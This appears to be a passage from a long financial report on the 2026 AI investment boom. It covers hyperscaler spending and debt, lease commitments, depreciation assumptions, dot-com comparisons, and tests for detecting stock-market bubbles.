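Slok became blunter in October. The summary of Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* put AI's financial payoff for the rest of corporate America at zero. He also warned that "mainstream corporate America is pulling back" on AI spending (Moore, 2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms*). If so, the second half of his June argument was coming true. But flat profit margins don't prove that the payoff was zero, since companies may pass their savings on to customers.

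AI stocks were falling again by then, and Slok called the fall "The AI Reset". In Apollo's *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?*, he described investors lowering their expectations of future cash flows. This resembled the repricing he had predicted in June, though AI stocks had set new records in between. Someone who sold on his June warning would have avoided the July fall but missed the recovery.

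Slok sounded more hopeful about AI itself on November 15, when he wrote that AI was making it easier to start a business and was creating far more jobs than it displaced. He based this partly on how companies using AI expected their own employment to change.

Five days later he argued that shares had become less attractive than high-quality corporate bonds. The bonds yielded around 6%, while the expected profits of S&P 500 companies were about 4.5% of their market value. This comparison makes shares look worse than they are, because it leaves out the potential for profits to grow, while most bonds make fixed payments.

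Apollo lends to and invests in AI infrastructure, and its education site, Apollo Academy (2025), offers a class on such investments. A collapse in AI spending could therefore hurt Apollo, which gives it a reason to play down the danger. But Apollo also manages large amounts of credit for its clients, so it gains when investors prefer loans and bonds to shares. Because these interests conflict, they are a poor explanation for Slok's warnings, though his advice to buy bonds deserves some extra caution.

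On 23 November the Boston University economist Laurence Kotlikoff published an interview with Slok, *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (Kotlikoff, 2026). According to Kotlikoff, Slok was cautiously optimistic but said AI would need to deliver major productivity gains to justify even the money already spent. He still saw no sign of AI in national figures for productivity or employment. That seems to conflict with his claim eight days earlier about job creation, unless the new jobs were still too few to show up in those figures.

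The two economists also discussed whether AI could raise productivity greatly without earning enough profit for its investors. Paul Krugman had raised the same possibility in July in *When the Chips Are Down*, where he argued that the spending made sense only if AI's benefits were large and the first companies to invest could keep much of them, despite cheaper Chinese competitors. Kotlikoff thought that large gains without matching profits would be bad for American shareholders but great for the country, unless a stock-market crash caused a recession.

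## Could the spending and borrowing on data centres go on?

In 2026 the hyperscalers planned to spend almost all the cash from their businesses on data centres and their equipment, and they also borrowed heavily. The strongest could afford to continue for at least another year or two. By July, though, lenders had begun to ask for better terms. Chipmakers would suffer if the spending merely stopped growing.

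### How much were they spending?

TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expected nine cloud companies to spend $886.7 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, about 90% more than in 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) would account for nearly 90% of the total, and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) for the rest. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had put the 2026 total at $830 billion. Subhani reports that TrendForce expected about $1.3 trillion in 2027.

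Analysts had badly underestimated this growth. The table shows their forecasts for the five American companies, taken from *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026).

| Spending in | Forecast in September 2025 | Forecast in October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $465 billion | $892 billion | +92% |
| 2027 | $495 billion | $1,131 billion | +128% |

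Some of the increase in spending paid for higher prices rather than more computers. Amazon raised its 2026 plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory had become more expensive, according to Fortune (2026). TrendForce attributed roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion in spending to rising component costs. The memory shortage raised the memory makers' profits and also the spending totals that investors took as a sign of demand. If memory prices fell, those totals could fall too, even if the companies built just as much.

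Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after its running costs but before it invests. Goldman Sachs expected the five companies to have about $778 billion of it in 2026 and to spend about $750 billion on capital expenditure, Murugaboopathy (2026) reported for Reuters on 29 July. That would take 96% of the cash and leave $28 billion for dividends, share buybacks and everything else. Amazon's capital expenditure had already exceeded its operating cash flow, leaving it with free cash flow of minus $7.6 billion, compared with plus $18.2 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had free cash flow of $19.6 billion in the second quarter, 23% less than a year earlier.

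### Where the rest of the money came from

Bonds were the largest source. A bond is a loan that the borrower divides into pieces and sells to investors. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold about $194 billion of bonds between January and 7 July 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Microsoft had sold none by late June, according to Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026). More than a third of the borrowing was in currencies other than the dollar, and Alphabet alone borrowed in six. Alphabet also raised just under $85 billion by selling shares in the second quarter, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

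Companies with this much cash coming in could have waited before borrowing. Amanda Lynam, who leads credit strategy research at Goldman Sachs, thinks they wanted to secure money early for a years-long building programme. She says in Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026) that, according to the hyperscalers, the spending takes three months to two years to bring in revenue.

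Private credit funds, which lend investors' money to companies without going through a bank or the bond market, were another source of loans. The Bank of England cites an estimate by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI's share of private credit rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

Much of this lending goes to a separate company that exists only to own a data centre. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Investors put $2 billion into the company, including $0.4 billion from the hyperscaler. Private credit funds and insurers lend the other $8 billion. The hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease at $1.1 billion a year, which is enough to repay the investors and lenders with a return of about 7%.

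The hyperscaler has spent $0.4 billion instead of $10 billion, and the $8 billion loan does not appear among its debts. But it has promised to pay $16.5 billion in rent, whether or not it needs the building. The BIS paper calls such deals "shadow borrowing". Under American accounting rules, the rent does not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet, its list of what it owns and owes, until the lease begins.

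### What the debt estimates count

Subhani gives two widely quoted totals without naming their sources: $450 billion to $490 billion of visible AI debt, and about $1.65 trillion of hidden debt and lease commitments.

The upper end of the first range matches an estimate by Goldman Sachs. Pound Sterling Live (2026) quotes Lynam as putting AI-related debt sales in 2026 at $489 billion, up from $322 billion in all of 2025. The hyperscalers sold only about 40% of that, and the rest came from other companies in the AI industry, including data-centre projects and borrowers with weak credit ratings. *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can't last forever* (Ma, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a narrower count by S&P Global, a credit-rating agency, which found $225 billion of bonds from the hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia.

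The $1.65 trillion comes from a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which Yamada (2026), in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, describes. Nikkei added up the leases that had not yet begun and the chips and servers that the five American companies had agreed to buy but had not received. The companies disclose these promises in the notes to their accounts, so they are hidden only from people who don't read the notes. Other researchers drew the line elsewhere:

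| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, for the end of 2025 | $662 billion | Five companies' leases that had not begun |
| Moody's, mid-2026 | $1.2 trillion | Off-balance-sheet deals, over $820 billion of them for data centres under construction |
| Nikkei, July 2026 | $1.65 trillion | Five companies' unstarted leases and undelivered equipment |
| Morgan Stanley, August 2026 | about $3 trillion | $1.1 trillion of unstarted leases and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments, with Nvidia and Broadcom included |

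Fortune (2026) reported the first of these, and Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported the last. Morgan Stanley's figure is larger partly because it covers two more companies and partly because the commitments were growing fast. Google's purchase commitments rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion by the latest quarter.

The visible and hidden totals can't meaningfully be added together, because the first measures new borrowing by hundreds of companies over part of a year, while the second measures promises that five companies had outstanding on a given date. The promises also differ from ordinary debt, since a company that has agreed to buy chips will get chips for its money and may be able to renegotiate. Moody's lease figure for 2025 adds up all future rent without discounting later payments, so the $10 billion data centre in the example above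 would count as a $16.5 billion obligation.

For chipmakers, these commitments are future sales, and Axios links them to the unusually fast growth of Micron and other memory makers. But suppliers and data-centre developers can also get loans of their own based on a hyperscaler's commitments. If the hyperscaler later cut its plans, those lenders could lose money too.

### How lenders reacted

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a government that investors consider safe to lend to. If a ten-year US government bond yields 4.5% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.3%, the spread is 0.8 percentage points, or 80 basis points. The spread compensates lenders for the risk that the company won't repay, and it tends to rise when a company wants to sell more bonds than investors are keen to hold.

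Until late June there was little sign of strain. The Bank of England found that investors had easily absorbed the hyperscalers' bonds and that spreads across the corporate bond market were still low by historical standards. Murugaboopathy's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle show a modest rise from 2025 to 2026:

| Time until repayment | Median spread in 2025 | Median spread in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
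| 2 to 4 years | 30 basis points | 40 basis points |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 basis points | 60 basis points |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 basis points | 118 basis points |

Ten extra basis points on $250 billion of new debt cost $250 million a year, which is trivial next to $750 billion of capital expenditure. Demand for the bonds weakened much more than borrowing costs rose. According to Apollo, investors ordered nearly five dollars of hyperscaler bonds for every dollar on sale in February, but less than two by July. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on the longest bonds in a $25 billion sale in July. Reuters put orders for that sale at 1.6 times the amount on offer and Ma put them at 2.5 times, but both figures show a drop since Amazon's March sale.

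Zach Ablon, who runs a credit sales desk at Goldman Sachs, said that early in the year about 15 insurers placed orders of $50 million or more for 30-year bonds in the larger AI deals. By the end of the second quarter, that number had fallen by about half. Insurers may have reached their limits for lending to one company. They may also doubt that anyone can predict a technology company's fortunes 30 years ahead; Ablon pointed out that Amazon was selling books online 30 years ago.

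Lenders also treated the companies very differently. In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB−, one step above "junk", the market's name for debt with a high risk of default. The price of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default for five years rose to a record $203,000 a year, or 203 basis points. The same insurance cost between 57 and 78 basis points for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. In February, investors had ordered $129 billion of Oracle's bonds when the company was selling $25 billion.

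The borrowing continued through the summer. By late August the hyperscalers were competing with the US government for lenders' money, according to *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026). Analysts at Lloyds Bank thought AI borrowing was helping to push up long-term interest rates in general. The US government's large deficit was also pushing them up, and the two effects are hard to separate.

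### Depreciation

Depreciation is the part of an asset's cost that a company subtracts from its profit each year. It depends heavily on how long the company expects to use the asset.

Suppose a server costs $300,000 and brings in $120,000 a year after electricity and other running costs. Annual depreciation is $100,000 if the company spreads the server's cost over three years, and $50,000 if it spreads it over six.

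| Profit from the server | Written off over three years | Written off over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Each of years 1 to 3 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Each of years 4 to 6 | $120,000 | $70,000 |
| Total | $420,000 | $420,000 |

The cash is the same in both columns, and so is the total profit if the server lasts six years. But in the first three years the company reports three and a half times as much profit if it assumes the longer life. If the server becomes worthless after three years, the company that assumed six still has $150,000 of its cost on the books. It must subtract all of that at once, which turns its third-year profit of $70,000 into a loss of $80,000. The assumed life matters more during a boom, because most of a company's servers are then too new for a mistake to have shown up.

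Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in July 2022, according to Hudson Labs, and in its 2026 financial year it used a range of two to six years. The Bank of England found mixed evidence on how long AI chips stay useful. Customers were still renting older chips during the shortage, which suggests a long life. But better chips kept coming out, and demand for the older ones could disappear once the shortage ended.

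### Why buildings and chips differ

On 29 July Microsoft announced that it would write off its data centres and office buildings over 25 years instead of 15. A day later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that data centres could earn money for 30 years or more, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. Both figures refer to the buildings. James Ooi, a strategist at the online broker Tiger Brokers, told Subhani that the land, buildings, power supply and cooling can serve several generations of chips, so the owner can spread the cost across those generations.

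This is reasonable, but most of the money goes into the chips. Microsoft (2026) said on its results call that about two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If $67 of every $100 goes on chips that last six years and $33 on buildings, extending the life of the buildings from 15 to 25 years lowers annual depreciation from about $13.40 to $12.50. If the chips lasted only three years, annual depreciation would rise to nearly $24, even with the longer building life. The Bank of England warns that a data centre can become outdated if it can't house the newest chips, so the buildings may not last as long as hoped either.

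Microsoft expected the change to add very little to its operating profit in the following year, but it had a larger effect on reported spending. When a company rents a building for most of the building's useful life, accountants usually treat the lease much like a purchase, and Microsoft includes such leases in capital expenditure. A 12-year lease covers 80% of a 15-year life but only 48% of a 25-year life, so after the change it would probably count as ordinary rent. Microsoft therefore lowered its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 to about $175 billion without changing its investment plans. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reports that the company also had $329.1 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

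### The July results and share prices

| Company | Sales | Spending | Shares after the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (29 July) | Azure, its cloud business, grew 43% | $41 billion in the quarter, slightly below forecasts | Rose |
| Amazon (30 July) | Fastest cloud growth in more than four years | Plan for 2026 raised to $220 billion | Rose |
| SpaceX (4 August) | Grew 92% | $18.4 billion in the quarter, far above forecasts | Fell |

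Mike Wilson, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, told Subhani that the market was "no longer rewarding AI investment on faith alone". SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that investors accepted Amazon's higher spending because its cloud business was growing so quickly.

Revenue does not fully explain the pattern. SpaceX's revenue grew faster than Microsoft's or Amazon's, but SpaceX spent more than twice its revenue, while Microsoft spent less than half of its $90 billion. Alphabet is harder to explain, because investors marked its shares down for heavy spending that summer even though it still had about $64 billion of free cash flow as of March, according to TrendForce's *AI capital expenditure floods the bond market*.

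The timing also complicates the comparison. Microsoft reported the evening before Citadel's purchase of Situational Awareness's shares set off a rebound in AI stocks, so its results can't explain all of the gain. SpaceX reported two days before insiders could start selling. The bond market gives better evidence that investors were distinguishing between the companies, because insurance against an Oracle default cost about three times as much as insurance against a default by its rivals.

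Amazon's profit included $53.4 billion of income from outside its normal business, mostly from its stake in Anthropic (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026). Its operating profit, which excludes this income, also beat forecasts.

### Was the spending sound?

The companies started with very little debt for their size. The hyperscalers with an A rating or better had, on average, almost as much cash as debt. Lynam calculated that the group could borrow about $2 trillion more and keep ratings above junk, and Moody's saw no imminent threat to their ratings. In City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*, Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British broker Hargreaves Lansdown, said off-balance-sheet deals looked modest next to the companies' cash flow. That understates them, since Nikkei's figure of $1.65 trillion is more than two years of operating cash flow for the five companies.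 But the payments fall due over many years, and some of Microsoft's leases run for 20.

Customers also wanted more computing power than the companies could supply. Jassy expected Amazon to remain short of capacity through 2027. Microsoft had $678 billion of signed contracts that it had yet to fulfil, 84% more than a year earlier. Without OpenAI, which relies partly on investors' money to pay its bills, the increase was 25%. Still, nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than the leading AI developers.

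The doubts are mostly about what happens if the growth continues. Goldman expected the hyperscalers to sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027. Lynam estimated that the main US market for highly rated bonds could lend them about $510 billion more before each was as large a borrower there as the biggest banks. Some of her clients thought that estimate was too high, because they already owned so many technology shares. At $400 billion a year, the companies would reach that limit in about 15 months if they borrowed only in that market. Lynam expected foreign bond markets and private funds, which had $4.5 trillion available to invest, to provide the rest, probably at a higher cost.

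The hyperscalers also invest in AI developers that then spend the money on the hyperscalers' computing power. The Bank of England warns that such circular deals can inflate revenue forecasts. A fall in Anthropic's value, for example, could both reduce Amazon's profit and make it harder for Anthropic to pay for Amazon's data centres. S&P thought the margin for error was narrowing and that customers would have to use and pay for much more AI to justify the spending plans, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). It was still unclear whether customers would get enough return from AI to do so.

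Microsoft's managers had thought about the danger of building too much. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that everyone was reading about 1873, the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said the company could protect itself by slowing its purchases of processors, its largest cost, because it orders them much later than it plans the buildings.

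That should reassure Microsoft's shareholders, but not those of Nvidia, SK Hynix or Micron, whose sales would fall first. Ablon described a similar outcome, in which slower spending growth hurts the suppliers while the hyperscalers' shares and bonds rise. Forecasts already showed such a slowdown. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expected spending of $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the following three years. Spending would stay at record levels, but the growth that had made chip shares so valuable would almost stop in 2028, just as new memory factories were due to open.

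## How well does the dot-com comparison fit?

In the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, investors bid up internet, telecom and chip shares until March 2000. The Nasdaq Composite then lost 78% in two and a half years. The AI boom resembled the dot-com boom in how fast chip shares rose, how few companies dominated the market and how much they built. But the leading companies of 2026 earned far more relative to their share prices than the dot-com leaders had. The main danger was that their profits might fall, as profits usually do when a boom in memory chips ends.

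### Who made the comparison

People who compared the AI boom to the dot-com bubble made different claims. Das (2026) thought AI valuations were far more extreme than those of the dot-com era. His article, *Déjà Vu All Over Again! Are Stock Markets Repeating Dot.com Mistakes?*, was published on 16 July, the day before the chip index entered a bear market. In HoweStreet's *AI Bust Fallout 'More Significant' Than Dot-Com* (2026), the fund manager George Noble was more worried about the damage that would follow a bust.

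Others had raised the comparison in June. After chip shares fell on 5 June, *Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported an analyst's fear that investors had got ahead of themselves. A few days later Owen Lamont, an economist who had previously seen no bubble, warned that "the season of chaos is at hand" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm*). He was referring to wild price swings and widening gaps between shares, which can occur without a crash.

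Alan Greenspan's phrase "irrational exuberance" came up again after he died in June 2026. Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, and in the late 1990s he was slow to raise interest rates because he believed computers were making workers more productive. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The man who invented the Fed’s magic trick just died* that former colleagues saw the same bet on productivity in the AI boom and hoped it would end better. Mark (2026) instead concluded in October, in *Greenspan called it irrational exuberance. The Nasdaq quadrupled anyway*, that a famous warning can come years too early.

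### The warning of December 1996

On 5 December 1996, Greenspan gave a long after-dinner speech about central banking, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (Greenspan, 1996). He asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", which could then fall for years, as they had in Japan. He did not say that American shares were too expensive. He added that central banks need not worry about a bursting bubble unless it threatens the wider economy, and that the crash of 1987 had done little harm.

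Investors still heard a warning, and the Dow dropped 2.2% when trading opened the next morning, but it closed only 55 points lower, at 6,381.94, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Irrational Exuberance 20 Years On*. An economist told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that Greenspan feared the Dow would reach 8,000 by the spring, because he could not then raise interest rates without causing a crash. The Dow reached that level in July 1997. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin had advised Greenspan not to discuss share prices publicly, because people would realise that Greenspan knew no more than anyone else, according to R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*.

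Crossing Wall Street credits the phrase "irrational exuberance" to Robert Shiller, an economist who had told the Federal Reserve two days before Greenspan's speech that shares looked expensive. Greenspan wrote in his memoirs that the phrase came to him in the bath. Shiller made it the title of a book published in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. He used it more specifically than Greenspan did, to mean a feedback loop in which rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further and find stories to justify them.

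The speech came more than three years before the peak:

| Index | 5 December 1996 | Peak, March 2000 | Low, October 2002 | Low compared with 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | about 1,300 | 5,049 | 1,114 | −14% |
| S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 | +4% |

Someone who sold stocks on Greenspan's warning missed a doubling of the S&P 500 and almost a quadrupling of the Nasdaq. If they had put the money in short-term government debt, they would have earned more than 25% by October 2002 and been ahead of someone who had held stocks. But to keep that lead, they would have had to buy back near the low. An investor who bought a fund of nearly all US shares on the day of the speech and held it for 18 years, through two crashes, earned 8.11% a year, according to Elfenbein (2014), *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*. Greenspan was right that exuberance could end in a long fall, but his warning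 was a poor signal to sell.

### The two booms on the same measures

| Measure | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100, price to expected profits | over 80 | 26 |
| S&P 500, price to expected profits | about 25 (March 2000) | 19.0 (October 2026) |
| Shiller ratio | 44 (December 1999) | 41 (August 2026) |
| Value of US shares as a share of GDP | about 140% | 240% |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | about 27% | about 40% (end of 2025) |
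| New US listings per quarter | about 119 (1999) | 48 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Infrastructure spending as a share of GDP | about 1.2% (telecoms, 2000) | about 2.8% (five companies, 2026) |

The Nasdaq 100 ratios come from Bloomberg data in an undated article on The Wealth Advisor. The 19.0 figure comes from FactSet data in *AI Bubble* by CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai. The Shiller ratios and the 240% figure come from Advisor Perspectives (2026).

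A share can look expensive by its Shiller ratio but much cheaper relative to expected profit. The Shiller ratio divides a share's price by the average inflation-adjusted profit per share of the past ten years, so that one very good or bad year doesn't distort it. Suppose a share costs $200, and the company earned an average of $5 a share each year over the past decade but should earn $10 next year. Its Shiller ratio is 40, but its price is only 20 times expected profit. Whether the share is expensive depends on whether the $10 will last. American shares were in roughly this position in 2026, with expected profits about twice the ten-year average.

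The Shiller ratio also has a poor record as a warning sign. Crossing Wall Street said in 2016 that it had shown the market as overpriced for almost all of the previous 25 years. Bonds were also a stronger alternative to shares in 2000 than in 2026. At the 2000 Shiller ratio of 44, $100 of shares corresponded to about $2.30 of average past annual profit, while inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around 4%. In August 2026 investors could expect shares to return about 1.1 percentage points more than such bonds, though that gap was less than half its average since 2010.

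Das was therefore wrong about the valuations of large listed companies as a group, but he had a better case with SpaceX, which was valued at nearly 90 times its past year's revenue. According to CEIBS, Goldman Sachs calculated in October 2025 how fast dividends would have to grow to justify share prices, and found the rate implausibly high but lower than in 2000.

New listings were a much bigger part of the dot-com boom than of the AI boom. Jay Ritter counted 476 in the US in 1999, and their shares rose about 71% on average on the first day. Only about one in seven of the technology companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 was profitable. In 2026, SpaceX rose 19% on its first day and SK Hynix's ADRs rose 13%. CXMT's 466% gain in Shanghai looks more like 1999, but CXMT was highly profitable.

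The AI boom involved more building than the dot-com boom, even relative to the size of the economy. Telecom companies spent roughly $120 billion in 2000, or about 1.2% of US output of about $10 trillion. The five big American cloud companies were on course to spend $892 billion in 2026, or about 2.8% of output of around $32 trillion. The 2.8% figure is somewhat too high for a fair comparison, because some of the money went abroad or on things like Amazon's warehouses.

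The telecom companies borrowed much of what they spent, and several, including WorldCom, went bankrupt when customers didn't appear. Most of the fibre-optic cable they had laid sat unused for years. The hyperscalers could pay for most of their building from their own cash, and they were short of computing capacity. However, the unused fibre stayed usable for decades and eventually carried the internet's growing traffic, whereas an idle AI processor may be obsolete in a few years. If the hyperscalers did overbuild, less of their investment would remain useful.

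#### Suppliers that finance their customers

In 2000, makers of telecom equipment lent their customers money to buy it. Suppose a supplier lends a start-up $100 million, and the start-up spends it all on the supplier's equipment. The supplier reports $100 million of sales but has only received its own money back. If the start-up fails and can't repay the loan, the supplier has in effect given the equipment away. Lucent, one of the largest suppliers, had promised customers about $8 billion of such financing, around a quarter of its annual sales.

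Similar deals exist in AI. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a heavy user of its processors, though it later scaled the plan back. Even the full amount, spread over several years, would have been less than a third of Nvidia's annual sales at the 2026 rate. Nvidia also buys shares instead of lending, so it gains if the customer does well. But such deals, like the hyperscalers' stakes in AI developers, can still inflate demand.

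### Cisco and Nvidia

Cisco made equipment that directs internet traffic, and in March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company. Like Nvidia, it sold essential hardware to the companies building new infrastructure.

| | Cisco, 2000 | Nvidia, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $555 billion | about $5,000 billion |
| Annual revenue | $18.9 billion | about $326 billion |
| Annual profit | $2.7 billion | about $180 billion |
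| Value divided by revenue | 29 | 15 |
| Value divided by profit | about 208 | about 27 |

The revenue figure for Nvidia here is four times its latest quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion (cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen, 2026). The profit figure assumes that Nvidia still kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue, as it did in the year to January 2025.

Cisco's shares fell 89% by October 2002, although its revenue in the year to July 2002 was the same as two years earlier. Its profit was 29% lower. Most of the damage came from the price-to-earnings ratio:

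change in value = (profit after ÷ profit before) × (ratio after ÷ ratio before) = 0.71 × (33 ÷ 208) ≈ 0.11

So Cisco was a sound company at an indefensible price. Its shares did not regain their 2000 record until December 2025.

Nvidia's shares could not fall that far in the same way. If its price-to-earnings ratio dropped from 27 to 15, which is low for a large technology company, and its profit held up, the shares would lose 44%. For them to lose 89%, profit would also have to fall by about 80%, which would take a collapse in spending on data centres.

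### Can anyone identify a bubble in advance?

Eugene Fama, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and says nobody has found a reliable way to predict the fall. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested his claim in *Bubbles for Fama*, using share prices for 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014. They looked for every case in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude recoveries from slumps, they also required a gain of at least 50% over five years.

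They found 40 such booms. In 21 of them, the shares crashed within two years, which the economists defined as a drawdown of 40% or more. The other 19 did not crash. A typical industry has a 14% chance of such a crash in any two years, so a boom raises the odds a great deal, and a bigger boom raises them further:

| Minimum gain in two years, both in total and beyond the market's | Number of booms | Share that crashed |
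|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Fama was still right about average returns. In the two years after an industry's shares doubled, they returned about 0% on average, the same as the market. The industries that didn't crash gained another 46%, and those that crashed usually kept rising first, by an average of 30% over six months. Computer hardware shares more than doubled again after March 1999, then fell 68%. Chipmakers and other makers of electronic equipment met the definition in December 1999, gained 31% in three months and then lost 75%.

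The booms that crashed tended to show the four warning signs Axios cited after the record second quarter: accelerating gains, wilder price swings, more sales of new shares and larger gains at younger companies. They also came when the whole market's Shiller ratio was higher. Heavy trading and fast revenue growth did not distinguish them from the other booms, because nearly all the booms had both. The pattern was similar in 107 booms outside the US, about half of which crashed.

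The evidence is weaker than the count of 40 cases implies. Four of the 21 crashes were part of the dot-com bust, and another four were part of the 1929 crash. The economists say that the cases are far from independent and that the thresholds they used are somewhat arbitrary.

#### Chip shares in June 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index rose from about 5,470 at the end of June 2024 to 14,270 two years later. Over the same period, the S&P 500 rose from 5,460 to about 7,500.

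gain in chip shares = 14,270 ÷ 5,470 − 1 ≈ 161%

gain in the market = 7,500 ÷ 5,460 − 1 ≈ 37%

difference ≈ 124 percentage points

This meets the test for a boom and falls just short of the table's 125% row. Read literally, the table implies a chance of between a half and three-quarters that a crash will happen by mid-2028.

However, the result depends on the index. Greenwood and colleagues weight companies by their full market value, while the PHLX index limits the weight of its largest members. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion in June 2024 and $5 trillion in June 2026, a gain of around two-thirds. It made up so much of the American chip industry that, by their measure, the industry may well have beaten the market by less than 100 percentage points. The comparable crash rate would then be closer to a third.

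The warning signs were mixed. In the study, acceleration (the two-year return minus the first year's return) averaged 1.23 for booms that crashed and 0.91 for those that didn't. It was about 1.6 for the PHLX index, because almost the entire gain came in the second year. The Shiller ratio was far above its average of 25 before crashes, and price swings had clearly grown. But the biggest winners were old companies, which weakened the case for a crash. Sales of new shares were weak evidence too. The study includes only companies that increase their share count by 5% or more, while SK Hynix's sale in July came to 2.4% and Alphabet's plan to raise $80 billion was about 2% of its value.

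The July sell-off did not meet the study's definition of a crash, because the chip index's drawdown was 29%, short of the required 40%. A 40% drawdown would have meant a close below about 8,780. Still, Fortune's *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (2026) reports that the index lost 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008. Of the 21 historical crashes, 17 included a monthly loss of at least 20%.

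Newer research is no more helpful on timing. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied American shares since 1980 that soared and then collapsed. Klement on Investing's *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon* concludes from their work that even someone who is certain of a bubble should not expect a sharp fall soon.

The fund manager GMO (2026) looks for other signs of a top: the most speculative shares collapse, solid companies do much better than the rest, and the overall market rises more slowly. GMO considered AI a bubble in January 2026 but did not yet see these signs. By late July there was some evidence for them. SpaceX had lost half its value and Sandisk more than half, while on the 28th the Dow was close to its record. But Sandisk was very profitable, so it was hardly speculative in the dot-com sense.

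### Statistical tests for explosive prices

Some economists look for bubbles in the shape of the price curve. Their tests assume that a share price has two parts, one justified by future profits and one that is a bubble. Investors will hold the bubble part only if they expect it to grow as fast as the return they demand. If they demand 9% a year and $20 of a share's price is bubble, they must expect that $20 to become $21.80 in a year. If there is also a 25% chance that the bubble vanishes during the year, it has to reach about $29 if it survives, a rise of 45%. A growing bubble should therefore make the whole price accelerate.

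In simplified form, the tests estimate δ (delta) in

next week's price = δ × this week's price + random change

For an ordinary share, δ is close to 1, so this week's price is the best guess for next week's. If δ is above 1, the price moves away from its starting point faster and faster. At 1.02, a $10 gap grows to $28 in a year. The statistician tests whether the estimate is too far above 1 to be due to chance.

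*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) tested 12 large technology and chip companies for bubbles from 2022 to 2026. An older version of the test flagged 11 of them, but it raises false alarms when price swings get larger. Sarkar and Wells's own version allows for changing swings and flagged six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. They dated the start of the bubbles in TSMC, Micron and Alphabet to September or October 2025 and found them still under way in spring 2026. The evidence was strongest for Micron. The same test found a bubble in the Nasdaq index in the 1990s but none after 2020.

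Their dates also show that such a finding is of little use to an investor. They placed a bubble in Nvidia between November 2023 and September 2024, but no crash followed, and a year later Nvidia was worth far more and its profits had caught up with the price. They dated the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, when the index was below 900. The index was still above 1,100 at its lowest point in 2002, so anyone who sold in April 1995 would have done better to hold on through the crash.

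The test uses only prices, so it can mistake a rise driven by accelerating profits for a bubble. Micron's profits accelerated in this way in the year to June 2026. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with no bubble, in which a new technology speeds up dividend growth for some years and then fades. A standard test raised a false alarm in 93% to 100% of the simulations, when it should have done so in 5%.

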